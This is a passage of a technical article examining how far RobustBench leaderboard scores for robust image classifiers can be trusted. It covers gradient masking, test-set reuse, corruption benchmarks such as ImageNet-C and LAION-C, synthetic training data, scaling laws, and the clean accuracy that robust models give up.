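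This seems to happen because the network adapts to the attack used in training. In some epochs of an unstable run, it classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. Li and colleagues also used the gradient of the loss to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the allowed radius after PGD stopped. For a successful attack, this estimate is close to zero. In the unstable run it rose sharply while accuracy under PGD barely changed, which means that PGD was stopping before it found the most damaging changes to the images.

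Some runs recovered without intervention. In those runs, clean training accuracy dipped slightly and the warning measure fell back almost to zero. Li and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the measure during training and adding random noise to the images whenever it passes a threshold.

This is mostly reassuring for leaderboard users, because AutoAttack caught the masking that PGD missed. Li and colleagues also trained the networks themselves rather than taking them from RobustBench. But when AutoAttack relies on Square Attack to give a model a realistic score, the model may be even less robust than that score indicates, as further runs of Square Attack showed for the k-winners-take-all network.

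### Repeated use of the same test images

No attack, however strong, can show whether a model suits the test images too well. Suppose 100 networks all have a true robust accuracy of exactly 70%. On 10,000 random images, the standard error of each score is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.46\ \text{points}$$

If the networks' errors were independent, the luckiest of the 100 would score a little over 71% on average. A developer who published only that one would report a gain of about one point that does not exist. Real networks misclassify many of the same images, so chance produces smaller differences between their scores.

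Adversarial training creates an opportunity for such selection. Robust accuracy on new images often falls late in training, so developers save many versions of a network and keep one from before the decline. If they use the test images to choose that version, its final score is slightly too high. Using separate validation images avoids this.

Repeated testing can distort scores more if developers use each score to decide what to try next. In the worst case, the error after $k$ tests on $n$ images grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a remedy, the Ladder, for competitions with hidden labels. It shows a competitor a new score only if that score beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. A competitor therefore learns little from small random differences, and the possible error barely grows with the number of submissions.

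RobustBench cannot use the Ladder, because the CIFAR-10 test labels are public and developers can calculate their own scores. It also publishes scores to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, which is one image in the CIFAR-10 test set.

Overfitting of this kind seems to be much rarer in practice than the worst case suggests. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants see a public ranking during each contest and a second set of test data determines the final ranking. They compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, those contests measured performance without adversarial attacks and ended after a fixed period, whereas researchers have been testing on the same CIFAR-10 images since 2009.

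CIFAR-10.1 is a more direct check, with about 2,000 newer images that researchers collected by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as they could. Ordinary classifiers scored several points lower on them, but their ranking barely changed, and the better models tended to lose less. If the leaders had ranked highly because they were fitted to the old test images, they should have lost more.

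Robust accuracy seems to behave similarly. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. *OODRobustBench* (2023) extended the comparison to 706 robust models and 23 changes in the source or condition of the images. Robust accuracy fell considerably on the changed images, but it was closely and almost linearly related to robust accuracy on the original test set.

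Given these results, test-set reuse is unlikely to explain most of the differences between models, but it could still have small effects. At 70% robust accuracy, a score on the 2,000 images in CIFAR-10.1 has a standard error of about one point, which is too large to show whether a particular model gained half a point from selection. A fall in accuracy on new images is also hard to interpret, because those images may be harder.

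The same difficulty affects a much larger test by Xie and colleagues. They attacked five leading ImageNet models on a million photographs from the web and found a significant gap between these results and those on the ImageNet test set. The photographs had no ImageNet labels, so the researchers treated each model's answer on the clean image as correct. With a million images, chance is no longer a concern, but the different kinds of photographs could explain the gap as easily as overfitting could.

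### How much of the progress could be an artefact?

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.04% for Mądry's 2017 network to 73.71% for the current leader, a gain of almost 30 points. If the leader resembles the nine adversarially trained networks that Xie and colleagues tested, stronger known attacks would lower its accuracy by about 0.2 points at most. Selection on the test images might account for another point, a generous estimate given how similar the networks' errors are. That would leave a gain of more than 28 points. A new kind of attack could still remove most of this gain, but only if it worked much better on recent networks than on Mądry's.

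The order of neighbouring networks in the table is less certain. The fourth and fifth have robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69%, a gap of 0.38 points, which is larger than the usual error from AutoAttack. But if only one of the two withstands the attack on 8% of the images, the standard error of the gap is about 0.28 points, so their order could easily be reversed on a new set of images from the same source.

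## Common corruptions: a fixed test set and how it aged

RobustBench's corruption tables involve no attacker, so developers cannot fit a model to the attack. But they can train it on images with corruptions similar to those in the test images, which have been public since 2019. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, the two sets that RobustBench started from.

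They wrote programs that imitate 15 kinds of damage, each at five severities:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The programs add random variation where possible, so each photograph gets its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran them once and published the corrupted images, so every model is tested on the same images. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images become 750,000, and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images become 3.75 million. RobustBench uses its fixed tenth of the ImageNet images.

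### Average accuracy and mean corruption error

RobustBench's score is a plain average of accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead used the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then:

$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

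The division adjusts for difficulty, since fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. It can also change the ranking. Here is an invented benchmark with only two corruptions:

| Network | Error on noise | Error on brightness | Average accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90% | 40% | 35.0% | 100.0% |
| Model A | 60% | 20% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Model B | 45% | 30% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

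Model B has higher average accuracy, but model A has a better (lower) mCE. AlexNet makes fewer mistakes on brightness than on noise, so a one-point difference on brightness counts 2.25 times as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, mCE would equal the average error, which ranks models exactly as RobustBench does.

A practical advantage of the plain average is that researchers don't need to agree on AlexNet's errors. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) took its AlexNet figures from another paper and mentions that researchers had prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways.

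Both scores reward clean accuracy as well as robustness. In RobustBench's ImageNet table, AlexNet's accuracy drops from 56.24% on clean images to 21.12% on corrupted ones, and an ordinary ResNet-50's drops from 76.72% to 39.48%. The ResNet-50 ranks higher even though its accuracy falls by 37 points and AlexNet's by 35. Hendrycks and Dietterich had also used a version of the mCE that counts only the increase in errors, and by that measure corruption robustness had barely changed between the two architectures.

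### An average is not a worst case

A corruption score gives partial credit, unlike an l-infinity score. If a model correctly classifies 60 of the 75 corrupted versions of a photograph, that photograph adds 0.8 to the total, while a worst-case score would count it as zero.

The leading CIFAR-10 network in the corruption table scores 92.78%, so it misclassifies an average of about 5.4 of the 75 versions of each image. We can't tell from this average what share of images it classifies correctly in all 75 versions. That share could be anywhere from zero, if the errors are spread evenly across images, to 92.78%, if they all fall on the same few images.

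The score is exact for the images in the test. The corruptions are fixed, so a stronger attack can't lower the score later and gradient masking can't inflate it. It is less certain that 15 equally weighted corruptions represent the damage a model will meet in use. For a roadside camera in a cold country, for example, snow will account for more than one in fifteen corrupted images.

Croce and colleagues suggested in 2021 that RobustBench might add corruptions optimised against each model, like the fog and snow that Kang's group used. None of the seven leaderboards includes such corruptions yet.

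### A rule that is hard to police

A model trained on the test corruptions will do well on them but won't necessarily cope better with anything else. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), the first version of the benchmark paper, said that networks should not train on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version discourages such training and asks researchers to disclose it. Researchers may train with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with standard augmentations (random changes to training images), such as cropping. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions, one for each group.

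An allowed augmentation can look much like a forbidden corruption. If a training program shifts several copies of a photograph sideways and averages them, the result resembles motion blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that networks trained on geometric changes of this kind did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, while colour changes gave no such benefit.

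To measure resemblance, they used an ordinary classifier's last hidden layer. For a given transform $t$, they calculated how far it moves the layer's values on average, written $f(t)$. They then took the distance from the average corruption $c$ to the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations $a$:

$$d=\min_{a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

They used the closest augmentation rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. An augmentation recipe can therefore consist mostly of changes unrelated to the test corruptions and still prepare a network for them.

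Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations and measured the distance in feature space between each combination and each corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6; brightness was one of the three exceptions.

### What happened on unfamiliar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues then wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, a checkerboard and wave patterns. They named the new set ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar") and set its severities so that a ResNet-50 trained with only default augmentation had about the same error rate on both sets. They fixed the selection before looking at how other augmentation methods performed on it.

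| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% | +0.7 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | +7.3 |
| AugMix (blends of altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| ANT (noise learned by an adversary) | 48.8% | 53.9% | +5.1 |
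| DeepAugment (changes to an internal representation) | 46.6% | 51.0% | +4.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | +7.3 |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over default augmentation shrank from 8.8 points on ImageNet-C to 1.1 on the new set. AugMix was almost level with Patch Gaussian on ImageNet-C but 4.2 points ahead on the new set. DeepAugment with AugMix still had the lowest error on both, so the gains on ImageNet-C were partly real.

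The new set does not seem to be harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that rely on better architectures or more data instead of special augmentation. Three did better on the new corruptions, and the other two did at most 1.1 points worse.

But resemblance to the test corruptions cannot fully explain the results. Photographs restyled as paintings look like none of the corruptions, yet the advantage of training on them over default augmentation also fell, from 5.7 points to 1.9 on the new set. The new ranking also depends on which corruptions were chosen. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been within 0.2 points of default augmentation.

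Mintun and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat corruption types as a small dataset and hold some back for a final test. The four extra corruptions from 2019 are unsuitable for this because they are too similar to the main 15.

### RobustBench's changes in May 2022

RobustBench responded to the overfitting problem by adding a second set of corruptions for ImageNet. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, had pointed out that the older programs treat a photograph as flat. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a moving camera blurs near objects more than distant ones. Their fog program therefore uses the distance $d(x)$ to whatever each pixel shows:

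$$I(x)=R(x)\,e^{-\beta d(x)}+A\,\big(1-e^{-\beta d(x)}\big)$$

Here $R$ is the original image, $A$ is the light from the fog and $\beta$ sets the fog's density. If half the light from a tree 10 metres away gets through, only a quarter gets through from a tree 20 metres away.

ImageNet photographs have no distance measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimated the distances with a neural network. On scenes with known distances, a model's errors on images corrupted using the estimated distances had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images corrupted using the true distances. The resulting test set, ImageNet-3DCC, has 12 corruptions at five severities, including camera flash, video compression and a few, such as sensor noise, that don't depend on distance.

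General trends on ImageNet-3DCC were similar to those on ImageNet-C, but some gains shrank. ANT beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matched it on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helped much less on the 3D corruptions. Mintun and colleagues found a similar difference, with the same addition lowering the error by 5.6 points on ImageNet-C and 2.7 on their new set. Results on two sets of corruptions, built in different ways, suggest that ImageNet-C overstated the benefit of adding AugMix.

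Croce and colleagues say they added the 3D set because it is more realistic and can show whether existing models have overfitted to ImageNet-C. But they still sort the entries by ImageNet-C results, so a model that has overfitted keeps its rank, and readers have to check the 3D results themselves.

In the same month, they corrected an image preparation error. ImageNet-C images are already 224 pixels wide and high, but RobustBench had been enlarging them to 256 by 256 and then cropping them to the central 224 by 224. This removed about 23% of each picture, and the enlargement may also have softened fine noise. The correction swapped the top two models. Errors in image preparation can therefore put the wrong model first, even when the test only involves classifying stored images.

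### LAION-C and models trained on the web

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C for networks trained on fairly clean photographs. Many newer models train on hundreds of millions or billions of images collected from the web, such as the LAION datasets. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that these collections already contain noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that the model saw similar corruptions during training.

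They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image and its colour channels sideways.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small pieces of other photographs.
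- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each corruption in LAION-C has five levels, from nearly harmless to so strong that people or a typical model can only guess. The 131,040 images are sorted into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take the same test as models. Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class.

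The table gives accuracy in percent. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, is the best of the models. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from 2024.

| | Average | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical Lines | Geometric Shapes | Stickers | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |
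| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |

Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" row combines several people. EVA-G's lead comes from the last three distortions. At the highest level, shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models sometimes guess the class from what remains of the background. EVA-G's lead therefore may not mean that it recognises the objects better than people do.

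The ranking changed moderately between ImageNet-C and LAION-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that about 17% of model pairs swapped places, ignoring ties. Some of these swaps may be due to the difference in class counts, because the comparison used all 1,000 classes for ImageNet-C and only 16 for LAION-C.

Li and colleagues show that LAION-C's images are harder than ImageNet-C's and less like LAION's. In one network's feature space, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. But they did not retrain a model without the damaged web images, so they could not establish how much of the high ImageNet-C scores comes from familiarity with such images.

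Familiarity with corruptions does not by itself make a model robust to them. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that CLIP transformers, which learn from images and captions on the web, coped worse with Gaussian noise than similar transformers trained in other ways. The main cause was the constants that rescale pixel values before they enter the network, and changing them made the CLIP models more robust. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), four CLIP-type models of the same size but trained on different data failed on between 13.2% and 25.8% of ImageNet-C images at the middle severity.

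The objection matters less for RobustBench than it could, because none of the twelve entries in its ImageNet corruption table is a CLIP model. The newest paper in the table is from April 2022. The table is out of date mainly because it omits the models that LAION-C was designed to test.

LAION-C will age the same way if its distortions enter training sets. When Li and colleagues trained one model on them, its accuracy on Vertical Lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. They did this to show that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them, and they ask others not to train on the distortions.

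### Corruption tests in 2026

Researchers have added newer test sets but still use ImageNet-C. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports the mCE on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C̄ and ImageNet-3DCC, so readers can see whether a gain on one set carries over to the others. *Back to Source* (2026) uses LAION-C's six distortions to test models that adapt while in use. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of such methods, still lists CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C among its benchmarks.

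Others have moved to models that answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests them with a broader range of corruptions, including geometric changes. Average accuracy can be misleading here too. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy. Some wrong answers became right, but these changes were unstable, and the models' confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were correct.

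### Does training against attacks help with corruptions?

On CIFAR-10-C it usually does, and l2 training seems to help more than l-infinity training. RobustBench's corruption table includes several networks trained against attacks:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 94.78% | 73.46% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | l-infinity | 85.32% | 76.78% |
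| WideResNet-70-16 | l-infinity, extra data | 92.23% | 82.82% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | l2, extra data | 95.74% | 88.23% |

The averages hide large losses on some corruptions. On 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, the standard network scored 74.4%, while three l-infinity networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Croce and colleagues point to spatial frequency as an explanation. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, which helps against noise, but more dependent on the coarse patterns that fog washes out.

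On ImageNet-C, the only l-infinity entry scores 36.09%, below the ordinary ResNet-50's 39.48%. Corruption lowers its accuracy by 33 points, compared with 37 for the ResNet-50, but its accuracy on clean images is eight points lower.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the networks also differ in size. The two best CIFAR-10 networks in the table above were also trained on extra images, which may account for part of their lead over the standard network.

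## Training data, model size and compute: what a rank compares

RobustBench's admission rules restrict how a model classifies images but not how developers train it, so developers can use any number of training images, any size of network and any amount of computing time. A model can therefore rank first because its training method is better or because its developers used a familiar method with far more images and hardware.

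Croce and colleagues included a column for extra data because such data clearly improves both clean and robust accuracy. But submitters say only whether they used extra data, and the record has no field for the number of images, the number of parameters or the amount of training compute.

### From 50,000 training images to 300 million

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which is enough for high clean accuracy but too few for adversarial training to reach its best results. In 2019, Carmon's group added unlabeled real photographs from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images and used an ordinary classifier to predict their labels. The resulting network reached 59.53% robust accuracy.

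Two networks from the same 2020 paper show how much such photographs can help. Both used the WideResNet-70-16 architecture. The one trained only on CIFAR-10 had 57.14% robust accuracy, and the one trained with extra photographs had 65.87%.

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the outside photographs with synthetic images. They trained image generators on CIFAR-10's own training set and used them to produce up to 100 million images. With these, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%, slightly more than with the real photographs.

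Better image generators raised robust accuracy further. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model called EDM. People cannot tell its images from the older model's, but EDM has a better Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, at 1.97 against 3.17. Training a smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, with a million images from the older model gave 60.73% robust accuracy, while a million from EDM gave 63.96% with the same batch size and number of epochs.

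The number of available images and the length of training are separate choices. Wang and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 images, however many they have generated. In their largest run, a fifth of the images in each epoch were real and the rest synthetic. Over 2,000 epochs, the network processed 100 million images, counting repeats, and each of the 50 million synthetic images was used 1.6 times on average.

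The table shows results for WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255:

| Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Marked as extra data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% | No |
| Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% | Yes |
| 1 million synthetic, older generator | 88.54% | 64.20% | No |
| 100 million synthetic, older generator | 88.74% | 66.10% | No |
| 1 million synthetic, EDM | 91.98% | 65.54% | Not listed |
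| 5 million synthetic, EDM | 92.58% | 67.92% | Not listed |
| 50 million synthetic, EDM | 93.25% | 70.69% | No |

The gain of 13.55 points came from both the additional images and longer training, of up to 2,000 epochs instead of 200. The longer training depended on the images, because long adversarial training makes a network overfit without additional images. Wang and colleagues found that EDM's images prevented this.

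On CIFAR-100, the same architecture scored 30.03% without additional images, 36.88% with additional real photographs and 42.67% with 50 million synthetic images. More data can also make up for a smaller network. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, a PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images scores 58.50%, which is higher than the much larger WideResNet-70-16 trained with none.

In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that synthetic images have helped less on ImageNet, and they set out to change that by scaling up both images and networks. Network size matters on ImageNet. In the collection that Croce and colleagues document, one paper's four ConvNeXt networks score 49.46%, 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70%, from smallest to largest.

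### Are synthetic images extra data?

RobustBench marks its CIFAR-10 leader as using no extra data, although the model trained on 300 million synthetic images, according to a note under the title. It marks 21 other CIFAR-10 entries the same way, though each used at least a million synthetic images. Another 26 of the 98 entries are marked as using extra data, and the remaining 50 used neither extra nor synthetic data. The best of those 50 ranks 38th, with 58.09%.

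The argument for this convention is that a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 draws only on the same 50,000 images and its built-in assumptions. In this respect, generating images resembles cropping or flipping the training images, which isn't counted as extra data. Anyone with CIFAR-10 and enough hardware can train such a generator, whereas a collection of outside photographs may not be available to everyone.

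The benefit of synthetic images can depend on the data used to train their generator, as Wang and colleagues found on TinyImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. Without synthetic images, a WideResNet-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 21.56%. Adding a million images from a generator trained on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%, while adding a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. A model can thus benefit from outside photographs through a generator trained on them, so RobustBench has good reason to treat the two kinds of generator differently.

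RobustBench includes the column because extra data gives a model an advantage, and the case against the convention starts from that reason. In the table above, real photographs added 8.73 points and synthetic images, with longer training, added up to 13.55, so a reader who looks only at the column will miss the larger advantage. The mark is also odd for one network that reached 71.7% after Bartoldson and colleagues trained it entirely on synthetic images, with no direct training on real photographs.

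RobustBench doesn't apply the convention consistently either. The second-place MeanSparse network is the first-place network with a step added after training, yet only the MeanSparse entry is marked as using extra data.

A yes-or-no column will become harder to fill in as developers find other uses for generators. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations of images, and reports consistent gains in robustness. These classifiers learn from the generator itself as well as from the images it produces. The convention correctly identifies the source of the information, but readers also need to know how many images a model used.

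### Do synthetic images resemble the test set too closely?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that synthetic images also inflate the scores. They found that large synthetic sets contain images more similar to the CIFAR test images than the original training images are. Synthetic training data helped most on the test images with the closest matches. Training on only the most similar 1% of synthetic images gave about the same robustness as training on all of them. Pan and colleagues conclude that models in effect train on near-duplicates of the test images.

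However, we should expect close matches in any very large sample. If ten people stand at random points along a 100-metre line, a newcomer at a random point will be about 5 metres from the nearest person. With 1,000 people, the distance shrinks to about 5 centimetres. Because this applies to every newcomer, a huge synthetic set should also contain close matches for new photographs from the same source as the test images. If it does, the model really is more robust on such photographs, and the score is not inflated.

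To show that synthetic images inflate scores, researchers would have to find that these images are closer to the test images than to new photographs of the same kind, or that networks trained on them lose more accuracy than usual on new photographs. The 1% result can't establish either, because its images were chosen by their similarity to the test set, which a generator trained on the training set can't access.

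An older experiment gives a simpler explanation for part of the benefit, which is that realistic images help even when nobody selects them for their similarity to the test set. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted six million synthetic images into ten groups by how easily a trained network could tell them from real ones, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training images. Training with the most realistic group gave up to four points more robust accuracy than training with the least realistic.

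Pan and colleagues' findings suggest that the gains are local. If a network is robust mainly near the images it trained on, 300 million CIFAR-like pictures will improve its robustness less on photographs from another source.

### What the scaling laws predict

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on scale. They adversarially trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. The main one gives the loss $L$ on the test set for a network with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ images:

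$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as it trains on more images. $E'$ is the loss that neither change can remove. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, and better images lower $E'$.

Training takes roughly 7,822 × $N$ × $D$ operations. Each adversarial training update takes about as much computation as 27 forward passes: 20 for the ten-step attack, one for the clean image, and six for the loss and weight update. An ordinary update takes about three, so adversarial training requires nine times as much computation per step.

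By this formula, Wang's best network, with 267 million parameters and 100 million images, took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations to train. The fitted laws implied that it was too large for that amount of compute and had been trained on too few images. When the synthetic images are good, network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate as compute increases.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a smaller network, with 79 million parameters, on more images, using Wang's training method and the same amount of computation. It scored 71.59% and now ranks third, while Wang's scored 70.69% and ranks fifth. The smaller network was also trained on somewhat better synthetic images, but the main difference is how the computation was divided between network size and data.

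The leader is a larger network trained on 500 million synthetic images, counting repeats, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Training took more than 10²¹ operations, well over five times as many as for Wang's network. The leader scores 73.71%, which the paper rounds to 74%. The fourth-place network has a redesigned architecture and used the same number of synthetic images as Wang's, but scores only 0.38 points higher.

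According to the scaling laws, further scaling will bring slow gains that level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times the computation used to train the top-ranked model. This would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors available in 2024.

The exact number is unreliable. The largest run behind the formulas took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of four billion. The plateau also depends partly on the choice of formula. For one of the generators, the version without an $E'$ term predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the lowest possible loss under the other two versions (0.55 and 0.56). The human study described earlier separately supports a ceiling near 90%.

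These predictions all assume the same training method and type of network, and Bartoldson and colleagues argue that real progress will require better ones. A team with enough hardware could probably take first place with the existing method, but each additional point will require more compute than the last. This near-term conclusion is safer because it stays close to the measured range.

### A benchmark that fixes the conditions

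Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, hold everything except the training method constant. They study fast adversarial training, which replaces the many-step attack used in training with one that needs less compute, usually a single-step attack. They rewrote 21 methods, including ordinary PGD training for comparison, in one codebase.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every method trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, batch size and image augmentation. The rules forbid outside and synthetic images. Pan and Yao cite *Rethinking RobustBench*, which they co-wrote, as evidence that synthetic images bias the scores. They set aside 1,000 training images to choose which version of each network to keep. They repeat each run with three random seeds and record training time and memory.

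Four of the methods also appear in RobustBench, where the networks differ:

| Training method | Network in RobustBench | RobustBench score | Score with the same ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% | 44.33% |
| GradAlign (keeps nearby gradients similar) | PreActResNet-18 | 43.93% | 47.99% |
| FGSM with a random start | PreActResNet-18 | 43.21% | 43.09% |
| Free (reuses gradients) | WideResNet-34-10 | 41.47% | 44.34% |

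In RobustBench, PGD training ranks first of the four methods and Free ranks last. Under Pan and Yao's conditions, GradAlign leads by more than three points, and Free is level with PGD. FGSM with a random start could rank almost anywhere in this order, because its score had a standard deviation of 5.33 points across seeds.

Even this comparison isn't fully controlled. Pan and Yao say they apply weight averaging to every method, meaning they test a running average of the network's weights instead of the final ones. But they list PGD training both with and without it. Weight averaging raises PGD training's score from 44.33% to 50.49% and moves it from 17th place to first. That six-point gain is larger than most of the differences between methods.

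This also changes Pan and Yao's main result, that good single-step methods can match or beat PGD training in much less time. None of these methods beats averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and on TinyImageNet the best one is ahead by 0.11 points, which is within the variation between seeds. Their advantage is speed, as the fastest method on CIFAR-10 scores 48.64% after about 30 minutes of training, while averaged PGD training takes nearly two hours.

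The ranking also changes with the attack and the dataset. Averaged PGD training ranks eighth on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack but first under AutoAttack. A method called NuAT ranks second on CIFAR-10, with 50.10%, and last on CIFAR-100, with 14.41%. Fixing the conditions makes it easier to see why two scores differ, but the resulting ranking may not hold under other conditions.

### The accuracy that robust models give up

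RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy but gives readers little to compare it with. The CIFAR-10 table has only one ordinary network, which ranks last and has 94.78% clean accuracy. The leader's clean accuracy of 93.68% is about one point below that network's, but almost six points below the 99.50% reached by the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

Bunzel adds the missing comparison in VanillaBench for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench tables. He subtracts an ordinary model's clean accuracy from each robust model's. The reference is either the best ordinary classifier on the dataset or an ordinary network with a matching architecture. Where he found no published figure for the same architecture, he used a related one as a proxy. The table gives the mean differences in percentage points:

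| RobustBench table | Models | Against the best ordinary model | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

The first comparison measures how much accuracy a buyer gives up by choosing a robust model over the best alternative, but much of that difference comes from the alternative's better architecture. The matched comparison is closer to measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself.

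Of the 184 matches, 94 are proxies, and some of these are poor. Bunzel compares WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. He appears to have used the same figure for CIFAR-100 by mistake. He lists one WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 20.21 points below its match, which implies a reference of 95.34%. By comparison, he gives an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The mean loss of 17.5 points is therefore too high. The 14.0 points from exact matches is a better estimate, though it comes from only ten models.

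The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because all 30 matches are exact, although the training recipes still differ. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel's reference for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 is 96.0%, while RobustBench's own copy scores 94.78%, so the choice of recipe alone can shift a gap by more than a percentage point.

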